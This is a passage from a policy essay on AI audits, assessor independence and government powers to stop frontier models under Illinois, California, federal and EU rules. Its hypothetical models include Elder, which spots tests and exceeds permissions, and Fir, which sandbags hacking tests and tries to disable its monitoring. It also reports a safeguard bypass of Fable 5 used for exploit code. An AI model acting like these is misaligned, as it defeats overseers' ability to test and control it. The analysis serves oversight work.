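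An adequacy assessor reading the same logs might notice that Elder wrote in 2,700 of the runs that it was probably in a test. If only the other 300 runs are informative, Elder could still be exceeding its permissions in 1% of real tasks. The framework has no instructions for the engineers about this, so the assessor would find it inadequate, even though nobody broke a promise.

A developer can also deviate from its framework by improving its tests. If the developer had realized that Elder recognizes the simulations, it might have replaced them with a month of closely monitored staff use. That would have provided better evidence, but if the developer had forgotten to update its framework, the compliance auditor would have had to report a deviation.

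Legislators favor compliance audits partly because two competent auditors will usually agree on whether a developer followed its framework. Assessors judging whether the framework is adequate may disagree, since estimates of catastrophic risk can differ by a factor of a hundred. But a developer can pass a compliance audit with a weak framework, and SB 53 and the Illinois law leave most of the framework's contents to the developer.

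### The Illinois audit from 2028

In Illinois, large frontier developers must hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large frontier developers, whichever is later (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The auditor examines whether the company met its obligations under the law, including the duty to follow its framework, and whether its internal controls are suited to meeting them. The framework duty begins on the same day as the audit requirement, so the first auditors will have no earlier year of legally required framework compliance to examine.

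The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including technical expertise in the safety of frontier models, and must follow generally accepted auditing standards. Those standards cover how to sample records and document conclusions, but not what makes a good test for deception. A compliance auditor can manage without that knowledge because the framework supplies the criteria.

The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain each deviation and recommend improvements. The word "substantially" leaves room for judgment. A company that kept 39 of 40 promises might seem to qualify, but not if the broken promise was to test for loss of control. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the report to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. It must keep the report for the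 life of the model plus five years. Levi and colleagues suggest that companies consider a trial audit first, so they can fix problems before having to publish them.

The FRONTIER Act would add a similar yearly audit for large developers across the country. The U.S. House of Representatives text goes into detail about access and money:

- **Access:** The auditor gets timely access to all the materials, staff and systems it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The company may require the auditor to work on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying.
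- **Financial independence:** Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result.
- **The report:** The lead auditor signs it, and it names everyone who worked on it, along with their conflicts of interest.

These rules prevent a company from paying more for a favorable report, but it can still hire a different auditor after an unfavorable report.

### California's verifiers and its register of auditors

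SB 813, which Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, lets auditors apply to become independent verification organizations (IVOs). According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency will designate IVOs based on their expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. The agency must publish the criteria by 1 January 2028. It must also write procedures for suspending an IVO over problems such as conflicts of interest, poor records or weak cybersecurity.

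The scheme is voluntary, as the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, confirms in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. A developer that hires an IVO may pay it reasonable market rates, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. Each IVO must report to the state every year on its methods, funding and any change in its governance, but the law doesn't require it to report its findings on any particular model.

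A developer gains little legally from an assessment. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, a court can consider an audit that met a standard identified under the law, but the audit doesn't settle the case. The original bill would have protected developers much more. Under the drafts collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), private bodies would have certified models, and a court would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. This presumption would have given developers equally strong reasons to seek certification and to look for the most lenient certifier.

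A later draft would have created a state commission to set safety standards, but legislators removed the commission on 24 August. BSA, a software industry group, welcomed the change but still called a state framework for IVOs premature. As enacted, SB 813 lets California choose qualified assessors but sets no state standard for them to apply.

AB 1405, the companion law, is mainly about compliance auditors. According to the summary of the enacted version in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the same agency must open a public register of auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may sell or carry out a covered AI audit without registering. SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that examines the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. The public will be able to report an auditor's misconduct, and the agency can remove the auditor from the register or refer the case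 to the attorney general.

An auditor may not seek or accept a job with the company while taking part in the audit. An earlier draft would have extended this ban for 12 months after the audit, but the summary of the final version mentions no such period. Such a period matters because AI companies are among the main employers of people with the right skills, and an auditor who hopes to join the company later has a reason to be lenient.

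The California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405 as premature. Its witness, Laura Bennett, argued that there are no objective standards for judging the quality of AI auditors, and that a register without clear standards would promote questionable audits and breed distrust, according to Citizen Portal, which covers public meetings. At the same hearing, Rob Ellerveld of the Transparency Coalition, which supports the bill, said that businesses couldn't work without audited financial statements and that registered auditors could give the public the same kind of confidence in AI systems. Bennett is right that AI auditing lacks such standards today, but accounting also lacked settled standards when Congress began requiring audited accounts for public offerings of securities in 1933. American accountants adopted their first general auditing standards in the late 1940s.

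Newsom has since ordered the agency to bring forward both laws' timetables, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026). The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) describes IVOs as having the expertise to review models objectively and recommend how to address the risks. It also asks experts to consider whether IVOs should verify the frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that developers already have to produce, a change that would make the voluntary scheme compulsory.

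### The FRONTIER Act's assessors, day by day

Under the federal bill, organizations that assess very large developers would need a license. To get one, an applicant would submit a plan describing its tests, metrics and staff qualifications. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have to find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan is adequate. A licensed assessor would review the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards against the bill's standard that a model's benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk.

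The table shows the latest dates for each step if an assessor delivers a report on 1 March.

| Date | Who acts | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Assessor | Sends the report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time |
| 15 March | Developer | Tells the assessor what it has done or will do about the recommended corrections |
| 22 March | Assessor | Gives the developer a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate |
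| 31 March | Developer | Sends the Under Secretary a post-assessment report that includes the opinion; publishes a summary and redacted copy of the original report |
| 1 September | Assessor | Sends the next report |

Because both recipients get the report at the same time, a developer can't delay bad news by arguing about it for months. The developer has to publish the report of 1 March but not the opinion of 22 March, so the public could learn that the assessor recommended ten corrections without learning that it thought the developer's response was inadequate.

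The assessor must also submit a supplemental report within seven days if new information shows that an earlier favorable finding no longer holds. The developer and assessor then have a week each to respond, and the developer must report to the Under Secretary within 21 days of receiving the supplemental report. The bill doesn't require these reports to be published, so people could keep relying on a favorable summary that the government knows is out of date. The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment at any time, such as after an incident. If the assessor determines that a model's inadequate safeguards pose an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours for a possible emergency order.

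The audit system would take a while to start. If Congress passed the bill on 1 July 2027, the licensing rules would be due in late December. Suppose the first assessor with room for a client got its license on 1 April 2028. Existing very large developers would then have until 1 April 2029 to hire one, and the first regular reports might not arrive until October 2029. If nobody qualified for a license, the duty to hire an assessor would never begin.

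### What happens after a bad report

The bill lists the violations for which a very large developer would pay a penalty: failing to hire an assessor, refusing access, not responding to a report, not obtaining an extra assessment that the Under Secretary orders, not publishing, and making a material misstatement in the post-assessment report. The list does not include receiving an adverse finding on adequacy or deciding not to make the recommended corrections.

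Suppose an assessor recommends that Elder's developer make ten corrections. The developer replies within 14 days that it will make four. The assessor writes that four are not enough, and the developer forwards this opinion to the Under Secretary by day 30. The developer has now met every deadline and can keep selling Elder.

A determined official might still be able to make some corrections compulsory, because the bill requires the Under Secretary to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license". But the clause appears among the rules for assessors, and only assessors have licenses to lose, so a developer would argue that the corrective action is also meant for assessors. Even if the official won that argument, the bill's list of penalties doesn't include breaches of these rules. An assessment might also show that a framework lacks something the bill requires,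 which would violate a different section.

Otherwise, the pressure on a developer would come from business customers, who could read the published summary before signing a contract, and from lawsuits, in which someone harmed by the model could show a jury that the company had ignored an expert's written warning. The Under Secretary could also keep ordering new assessments. This may be enough for a company that depends on its reputation, but probably not for one that expects a large first-mover advantage. Congress could address this by penalizing a developer that goes ahead after its assessor has rejected its response.

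The assessor has more to fear from a bad outcome than the developer does. It would lose its license if models it had verified turned out not to meet the standard, unless it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to make. This risk counteracts the temptation to please a paying client. It may also lead assessors to protect themselves by listing every conceivable weakness, which can make the most important recommendations hard to find.

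### Immunity for assessors

Only someone who suffered serious physical injury, or the family of someone who died, could sue a licensed assessor over losses from a catastrophic risk in a model it had assessed, and only if the assessor's willful misconduct caused the injury or death. The bill takes its definition of willful misconduct from the law that protects makers of vaccines and other products used in public health emergencies. Anyone suing would need clear and convincing evidence, and could not demand the assessor's files until the court had considered a motion to dismiss the case.

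Because the exception covers only death and serious injury, a bank that lost $2 billion in a cyberattack could not sue even an assessor that had lied in its report. The assessor could lose its license, and federal law already makes it a crime to lie to a government agency.

The argument for giving assessors immunity is that there might be none without it. After a disaster, lawyers would sue everyone who had approved the model. An assessor with $50 million in capital can't pay for a $10 billion catastrophe, and an insurer would struggle to price a policy for an event that has never happened. Qualified groups, some of them nonprofits, might decide the work isn't worth the risk of bankruptcy.

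The case against giving auditors immunity is that fear of a lawsuit is one of the few things that make them resist a client. Accountants can face negligence claims when they approve false accounts, and people still go into accounting. Immunity also takes away an insurer's reason to check whether the auditor is working carefully.

The size of the possible loss weakens both arguments. This assessor can't lose more than it has, so liability above $50 million wouldn't deter it any more than liability of $50 million. Congress could therefore cap damages at a multiple of the yearly fee. With a fee of $10 million and a cap of five times that, an assessor could lose up to $50 million for careless work, and an insurer would know the most it could owe. Complete immunity for negligence is more than is needed to attract assessors, and it is hard to see why the protection should cover deliberate lies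 about risks to property.

### When the developer chooses and pays

Most of these schemes let the developer choose its own checker.

| Scheme | Question for the auditor | Compulsory? | Who chooses the auditor | How auditors qualify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, from 2028 | Compliance | Yes | Developer | Competence standard in the law |
| SB 813 | Risks of a system or model | No | Developer | State designation |
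| AB 1405, from 2029 | Compliance with state law | Only registration | Company under audit | State register |
| FRONTIER Act, large developers | Compliance | Yes | Developer | Competence standard in the bill |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | Adequacy | Yes | Developer | Federal license |
| California's November proposals | State safety standards | Yes | Possibly the state | State license |

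The best evidence on how much it matters who pays the auditor comes from a two-year randomized trial with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, India. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, describes the trial. Industrial plants in Gujarat had to have a yearly environmental audit, and each plant hired and paid its own auditor. The researchers randomly placed 233 of 473 plants under a different system, in which auditors were assigned at random and received a fixed fee from a central fund. Engineers repeated the measurements at some of the plants, and in the second year the auditors' pay depended partly on their accuracy.

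Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust). Repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, which suggests that the auditors were making them up. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limit. Plants audited under the new system then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters cut theirs the most. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so much of the improvement came from the change in incentives rather than from better auditors.

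The trial changed four things at once, so it can't isolate the effect of random assignment. It also concerned a physical quantity that a second engineer can remeasure. No instrument accurately measures a model's alignment, so a regulator can't check an adequacy assessor's conclusion in the same way.

A regulator could still adapt the idea by rerunning a sample of the assessor's tests on a saved copy of the model, which would expose invented or selective results. It could also give assessors a model with a planted flaw, as Anthropic did in its blind audit, and see who finds it. An assessor that repeatedly missed planted flaws would have trouble defending its license.

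Rif Saurous, who works at the auditing nonprofit METR, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships with the [AI] labs", CalMatters reports. SB 813 and the FRONTIER Act both ban fees that depend on the result, but this doesn't remove the pressure, because auditors still want the companies to keep working with them. If an assessor earns $10 million a year from each of two developers, and a harsh report has a one in four chance of losing it a client, the report costs it an expected $2.5 million a year, even though the contract contains no improper terms.

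California's November report suggests that the state consider assigning evaluations to auditors. The state would also license auditors and revoke the licenses of those that lose their independence or lack expertise. UA.News adds that IVOs would give regulators their findings unredacted, so developers couldn't soften them first.

Assigning assessors to developers would remove most of the expected loss in the example, since a developer could no longer drop an assessor for being harsh. The industry could still fund the assessments. Illinois will charge large developers a share of the cost of running its law. A state could collect assessment fees the same way and pay the assessors from the fund, as the researchers did in Gujarat.

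There are some good arguments for letting developers choose their own assessors. A company that wants to find its own flaws may choose a better assessor than an official would. Each new assessor needs months to learn how the company's systems work, and every extra person with access adds to the risk that secrets will leak. An official could also assign an unsuitable assessor to a company the governor dislikes. A state could address much of this by assigning assessors from a licensed pool for several years at a time, letting developers object to an assessor for a stated conflict of interest, and allowing them to hire additional assessors of their own.

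Another November proposal would fund CalCompute, a public computing project, through a surcharge on the fees AI companies pay auditors. This works slightly against the other proposals, because the surcharge adds more to the price of a thorough assessment than to that of a quick one. Developers would have another reason to keep the scope small if they negotiate it. A charge on revenue or computing power would raise the same money without this effect.

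### What an assessor has to see

To judge alignment, an assessor needs to see much more than a compliance auditor does.

| Question | Material needed | Why the developer's summary isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| Did training reward misconduct? | Training tasks, scoring code, high-scoring runs | The developer may not have noticed the loophole |
| Does the model recognize tests? | Its full reasoning, saved versions, freedom to run new tests | The developer's count may miss unspoken suspicions |
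| Does it hide what it knows? | The weights, or tools that run on them | Honest and dishonest models can give the same answers |
| Has it misbehaved at work? | Logs of internal use, with the means to search them | A search can miss whole groups of incidents |
| Did the developer keep its promises? | Framework, test records, interviews | It might leave out failed or repeated tests |

OpenAI's agreements with its four outside evaluators cover much of this material. The FRONTIER Act would give assessors unredacted records and access to systems. The developer could impose only security rules "narrowly tailored" to protecting secrets, and the assessor would have to describe any material limit on its access in its report. The November report calls for "sufficient" access, which leaves the details to the legislature.

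Companies reasonably object that giving assessors wide access to a model makes it easier to steal, and a stolen copy of the weights could do more damage than an assessor might have prevented. Assessors can reduce this risk by working on the developer's computers and taking away only their conclusions, but then they depend on the developer to provide genuine copies of the model and logs. An assessor could record a digital fingerprint of the model it tested and later compare it with the fingerprint of the model the company released.

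Audits can differ greatly in depth, so *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes grading them on four AI Assurance Levels. At the first level, auditors examine a system for a limited time. At the fourth, they continuously verify the company's claims, using methods designed to work even if the company is trying to deceive them. The paper recommends the first level as a baseline for frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

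Grades would help a reader who sees only that an auditor found no serious problem. For Elder, that finding could come from two weeks of interviews or a year with full access to the training logs. A legislature could also tie the required level to the danger, so that a developer with a model capable of escaping its controls would need a deeper audit than one whose model can't use tools. But the higher levels rely on methods nobody has fully worked out. If a law required them now, developers would have to either wait or accept an audit that met the level in name only.

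### How many assessors there are

No organization is a designated IVO yet. California hasn't published its criteria, and the federal license exists only in a bill. The candidates include METR, Apollo Research and the other groups that already test models for the large developers. They are small compared with the companies they would assess, and they specialize, so any one of them would struggle to cover biological weapons, cyberattacks, alignment and corporate governance at once. The FRONTIER Act would let an assessor subcontract parts of the job to organizations that meet the same independence rules, so a large accounting firm could hold the license and hire specialists.

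METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 worth of access to AI models, which OpenAI provided free of charge, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article on the website of Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. METR had to read far more agent messages than people could manage, so it used a model from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack. METR therefore relied on the company it was investigating for both its budget and its main tool, though that doesn't make its findings wrong. Using a second developer's model to check a sample of the results would reduce this dependence.

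Finding staff should be a bigger obstacle than cost. If a very large developer needed two assessments a year and each used $400,000 of computing, the total would be $800,000. That is less than 0.03% of the more than $3 billion a year that a company at the FRONTIER Act's spending threshold spends on AI. Staff are hard to find because AI developers pay the same people very well. Many experts who have worked for a developer own shares in it, and an independence rule would have to make them sell those shares.

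A small market also weakens enforcement. If only two assessors had licenses, revoking one's license would leave the other with more clients than it could handle, so an official might tolerate poor work. The FRONTIER Act would have the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, report every year on the number of licensed assessors, their capacity and their independence. These reports would document the shortage but wouldn't relieve it. A legislature could require assessments of only the most capable models at first and cover more models as more assessors qualify, or let government institutes such as Britain's AISI do some of the work.

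### Evaluators inside the laboratories

An assessor who visits twice a year sees what the company has prepared. In September Dario Amodei proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in Engadget's *California governor wants to implement a kill switch for frontier AI models*). According to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026), Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its competitors, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it. OpenAI then reached agreements with four evaluators. Newsom's September order also asked experts to consider requiring developers to have an IVO on site.

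A resident evaluator can read internal discussions, notice that a test is missing from a report, and ask an engineer why. This would have been useful in 2026, when several incidents began as mistakes in setting up tests. An evaluator who had checked the network settings beforehand could have prevented harm.

But people who work alongside a company's staff may come to adopt its assumptions. American bank regulators have long kept examiners at the largest banks. A 2009 review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York by David Beim, a business school professor, found that its supervisors had been too deferential to the banks they oversaw. Rotating evaluators every year or two would help, as would having someone who works off-site write the final judgment.

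Under a voluntary pledge, the company can also end the arrangement and decide how much evaluators can publish. For example, readers of METR's report on Anthropic's research can't judge whether the company had good reasons for its redactions. A law could require that a regulator receive the full text and review the redactions, as the FRONTIER Act would for its assessment reports.

The federal government has so far relied on a voluntary agreement. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord under which the companies are to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called it morally binding, but it has no legal force. Newsom complained that Washington is leaving the companies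 to police themselves, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

The accord may still encourage the remaining companies to hire an auditor, and it gives the signatories' boards a reason to read the auditor's report. However, a company that withheld its training logs from the auditor, or replaced the auditor after a bad report, would face no penalty under the accord. From 2028, the Illinois attorney general will at least be able to sue a developer that has no audit.

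## Powers to stop a model and their limits in court

An assessor can conclude that a model is dangerous, but only a government or a court can force the developer to stop using it. A legislature can require official approval before a model goes on the market, or it can give officials the power to intervene. If officials do nothing, the model stays off the market under an approval rule but can be released under a power to intervene.

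The choice between an approval rule and a power to intervene matters most when the agency is short of staff. Suppose developers submit 40 models a year and officials can examine only 25. Under an approval rule, 15 models are waiting after one year and 30 after two, and most of them are probably safe. Under a power to intervene, 15 unexamined models reach the public every year, and one of them may be dangerous.

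Of the American texts, only the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act has a full approval rule. China's filing process works like an approval rule for public-facing services. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill falls in between, because it would make federal testing a condition of release but set no pass mark. SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law neither require approval nor authorize stop orders. The other proposals and the EU's AI Act rely on intervention.

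### Five ways to stop a model

| Text | Trigger | Who decides | When it takes effect | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Imminent catastrophic risk | Secretary of Commerce | When the developer receives the order | Hearing in the department, then a federal court in Washington |
| Anthropic's draft | Imminent risk on the same scale, from three listed causes | Federal judge in Washington, at Commerce's request | When the judge orders it | The judge decides first |
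| AI Kill Switch Act | Loss of control, hidden capabilities, evading shutdown, 10 deaths or $100 million in damage | Secretary of Homeland Security | Not reported | Not reported |
| California's November proposal | A dangerous system that the company refuses to contain | State officials | Immediately | Challenge in court |
| EU AI Act | "Where necessary and appropriate" | European Commission | When the Commission's measure requires | EU courts |

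The U.S. House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use. The order could cover everything or only certain users, purposes or safeguards. A developer served with a provisional order would have to stop at once and would have 10 days to ask for a hearing, which an officer chosen by the Secretary could conduct. The Secretary would have to rule on the request within 30 days of receiving it. The provisional order would lapse no later than 45 days after it was served, unless the Secretary had issued a final order by then. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it after making a new finding.

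No court could review the provisional order until a final order was issued, except on a claim that the law itself is unconstitutional. The federal district court in Washington could then overturn the final order if it was arbitrary or unlawful, but the model would stay off during the review unless the court ordered otherwise. A developer could therefore lose about six weeks of business before a judge looked at the evidence.

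The bill has some good protections against abuse. The Secretary must normally give the developer a chance to fix the problem first, must hand over the information behind the order, and can't issue a second provisional order on the same facts. But the Secretary has to prepare a technical assessment only if the department has already published relevant methods, so a department that published none could skip the assessment. The department would also have to publish its final orders but not its provisional ones.

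Anthropic's draft bill would have a judge examine the evidence before a model is stopped. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Going to a judge first need not be slow, since federal judges can issue temporary restraining orders within hours, but the judge would have to make sense of contested technical evidence in that time.

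Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed the AI Kill Switch Act in July. The bill would require developers to build the technical means to shut down, slow or suspend their models, and would fine violators up to $20 million a day, according to Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). It would cover companies with at least $500 million in yearly AI revenue. The Secretary of Homeland Security would consult the director of national intelligence and the Secretary of Commerce before using the switch.

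CalMatters reports that California's shutdown power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong, and that large developers would have to show that they can shut down their models. The legislature still has to decide how dangerous a system must be before the state can shut it down and how a developer could appeal. Even without a special appeal procedure, a developer could ask a state court to review an order, as it can with most decisions by California agencies.

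**The European Union.** Since August 2026, Article 93 of the AI Act has allowed the Commission to ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. The Commission can fine a provider that doesn't comply up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office can first hold a structured dialogue with the provider, a step better suited to a slow disagreement about safeguards than to an emergency. The power covers only the EU market, so a provider could withdraw a model there and keep selling it elsewhere.

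### Misalignment without an imminent disaster

Suppose government testers examine Fir, an invented model already on sale. They find that it deliberately fails hacking tests it can pass and that it tried to disable its monitoring in 12 of 400 long tasks. None of the attempts worked, and nothing suggests that Fir is about to hurt anyone.

Fir would probably meet the trigger in the AI Kill Switch Act, because concealing capabilities is one of the events the bill lists. The Commission could probably act too, since "necessary and appropriate" is a flexible standard and the EU's Code treats deception as a possible source of loss of control. In California the outcome would depend on the company, because the state would have no refusal to act on if the company took Fir offline or added controls that worked. Under Anthropic's draft, a judge would probably ask what Fir was likely to do soon, which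 the government could not say.

The effect of the FRONTIER Act is harder to predict because of its definitions. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material chance of a disaster. The government could argue that Fir presents such a chance today, even if the disaster is years away. A developer would reply that every existing risk is present, so this reading would make "imminent" pointless. Congress could settle the question by specifying whether the risk or the harm has to be near.

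If harm must be imminent to justify stopping a model, some serious dangers will never qualify. Suppose a model has a steady 2% chance of causing a catastrophe each month. An official could not say that a catastrophe is likely in any given month, even though the chance of one within a year is about 21%. Evidence that harm is coming within days may also appear only after the model has escaped or an attacker has received its help.

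A fast order would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face either, because the attack was over before OpenAI realized that the agents were probably its own. Until then, no official would have known which company to serve with the order. An order could still have prevented further tests of the same kind. But Baker Botts notes that no incident the leading laboratories had disclosed by early November had caused widespread deaths or more than $1 billion in damage, so the government would have had to argue that a small attack was evidence of a much larger risk.

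### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The best-known American stop order came in June 2026, under a law Congress had not written for stopping AI models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They shared an underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license before any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, could use either model in any country. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

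According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern. The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the technique made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

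Anthropic considered the bypass minor. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but it was right to compare Fable with what attackers could already use. If the weaker models could produce the same exploit, withdrawing Fable did little to hinder attackers.

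Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs an export license. It had used such letters fairly regularly for chip sales to China, but never so broadly, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review essay on the letter, mainly questions whether using a model over the internet counts as exporting it. Sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export, but a person chatting with Fable never sees its weights or source code. Under Commerce's 2016 rule, potential access to technology alone isn't enough to count as an export.

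Commerce could answer that users can extract a model's abilities by training another model on its answers (distillation). It also cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses in certain countries, including China and Russia, but applied the restriction to foreigners from every country. Rozenshtein thought the legal framework plausible on its face, but he pointed out that the House had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access. The bill would probably have been unnecessary if existing law clearly covered remote access.

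The government let some American organizations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Access returned the next day, 19 days after the order. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. It had also agreed to work with the government on the release of future models and to report malicious activity, according to a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

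No court ruled on the order. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on the ground that the order went beyond the export control statute (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US*, 2026), but dropped the case once it had access again. A provisional order under the FRONTIER Act could also end without a court ruling, since 19 days is well within the six weeks before ordinary court review begins.

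The episode also gave the government bargaining power over later releases. A 2 June executive order had asked developers to voluntarily share new models up to 30 days before release. S&P Global (2026) reports that the export control chief, Jeffrey Kessler, said at a July hearing that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't do so. OpenAI had already limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. A voluntary process backed by that threat starts to resemble an approval rule, but without a published standard or a deadline.

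The FRONTIER Act is meant to prevent improvised orders by making its procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to stop a model over an imminent catastrophic risk. But an official who cited a lesser danger, such as foreign military use, could argue that the restriction did not apply and send another export letter. The June order might well have fallen outside the restriction, because neither side's account of the bypass clearly describes a risk of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

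The suspension also has little bearing on alignment. The dispute was over whether people could misuse the model, and the government could test that by trying the prompts. A stop order based on a model's hidden tendencies would have to rely on weaker evidence.

### How high the bar should be

If dangerous models are rare, officials will often be wrong when they order a model stopped. Suppose one new model in 50 is dangerous, and the government's evidence triggers an alarm for about 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. Among 50 models, there would be about 0.9 correct alarms and 4.9 false ones. If officials acted on every alarm, about five in six orders would stop a safe model.

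A mistaken order can be expensive. Anthropic says Fable had been deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and a sudden shutdown breaks software that businesses use. A mistaken order can also reduce safety. According to a letter described by Gizmodo, the June order kept American cybersecurity professionals from using the models for defense.

Political misuse is a more serious worry because better tests wouldn't prevent it. The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic in February, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with comparable hacking capabilities. These facts don't prove that the order was a punishment, since the Amazon report did exist. But a company that fears a shutdown may avoid criticizing the officials who can order one, even if they never use that power.

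The case for a lower bar is that a temporary stop costs much less than a catastrophe. If a model provides $50 billion in benefits a year, stopping it for 45 days costs about $6 billion. An order is then worthwhile if it has more than about a 0.6% chance of preventing a $1 trillion loss, so even a policy that was wrong five times out of six could be justified.

This argument is strong for short orders but weakens the longer an order lasts. The FRONTIER Act partly reflects this by requiring only a preliminary determination for the first 45 days and a full written finding after that. But it requires the same level of danger at both stages. Congress could let evidence like Fir's justify a short, limited order, such as one to disconnect the model from outside systems, and keep the higher standard for a full shutdown. The risk of political misuse is a reason to have a judge review even a short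 order within days, and to make the government apply the same published test to every developer.

### Free speech and a license to release

An approval rule in the United States would face a First Amendment challenge. Courts are particularly suspicious of prior restraints, which require permission before someone speaks, because officials can suppress speech without proving that it did harm. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that the First Amendment likely protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. They think it also protects what people write with a model, although the model itself has no speech rights.

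The closest precedent on code concerns Daniel Bernstein, who wrote an encryption program and objected to needing a government license to publish it. A federal district court ruled in the 1990s that his source code was speech. The Supreme Court never ruled on the dispute, so the decision doesn't bind other courts. The precedent also fits AI weights poorly, because programmers can learn ideas by reading source code, while hardly anyone can learn anything by reading billions of numbers.

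Mark and Scher expect courts to allow approval rules that have enough procedural safeguards. The Supreme Court described such safeguards in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship. The Court held that a censor must act quickly, go to court to stop a film, and prove there that the law doesn't protect it. If a court applied this standard to AI models, an alignment prerequisite that put the burden of proof on the developer would be hard to defend. Anthropic's draft, which makes the government go to a judge first, would be easier to defend than an order that no judge can review for six weeks.

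The court has been more lenient with permit rules that ignore the content of speech, so a legislature should be careful about what it tests models for. A limit on how often a coding agent breaks into other people's computers regulates conduct, while a pass mark for acceptable answers, like China's, regulates what a model tells people. An American court would almost certainly strike down a pass mark that covered political opinions. Rules against lying are a borderline case. A rule against deceiving users about completed work resembles ordinary consumer protection, but a general duty to tell the truth would make officials decide what is true.

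Opponents of licensing can argue, with good historical support, that the First Amendment grew partly out of hostility to English laws requiring printers to have a license, and that a language model is also a tool people use to write. Supporters can point out that the government already approves aircraft, new drugs and nuclear reactors before anyone may use them, and that an agent running commands on a power company's network has more in common with those than with a printing press. Each comparison fits some uses of the same model, so a rule limited to dangerous actions by agents is much more likely to survive a court challenge than one that covers everything a chatbot writes.

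### Vague standards and agency judgment

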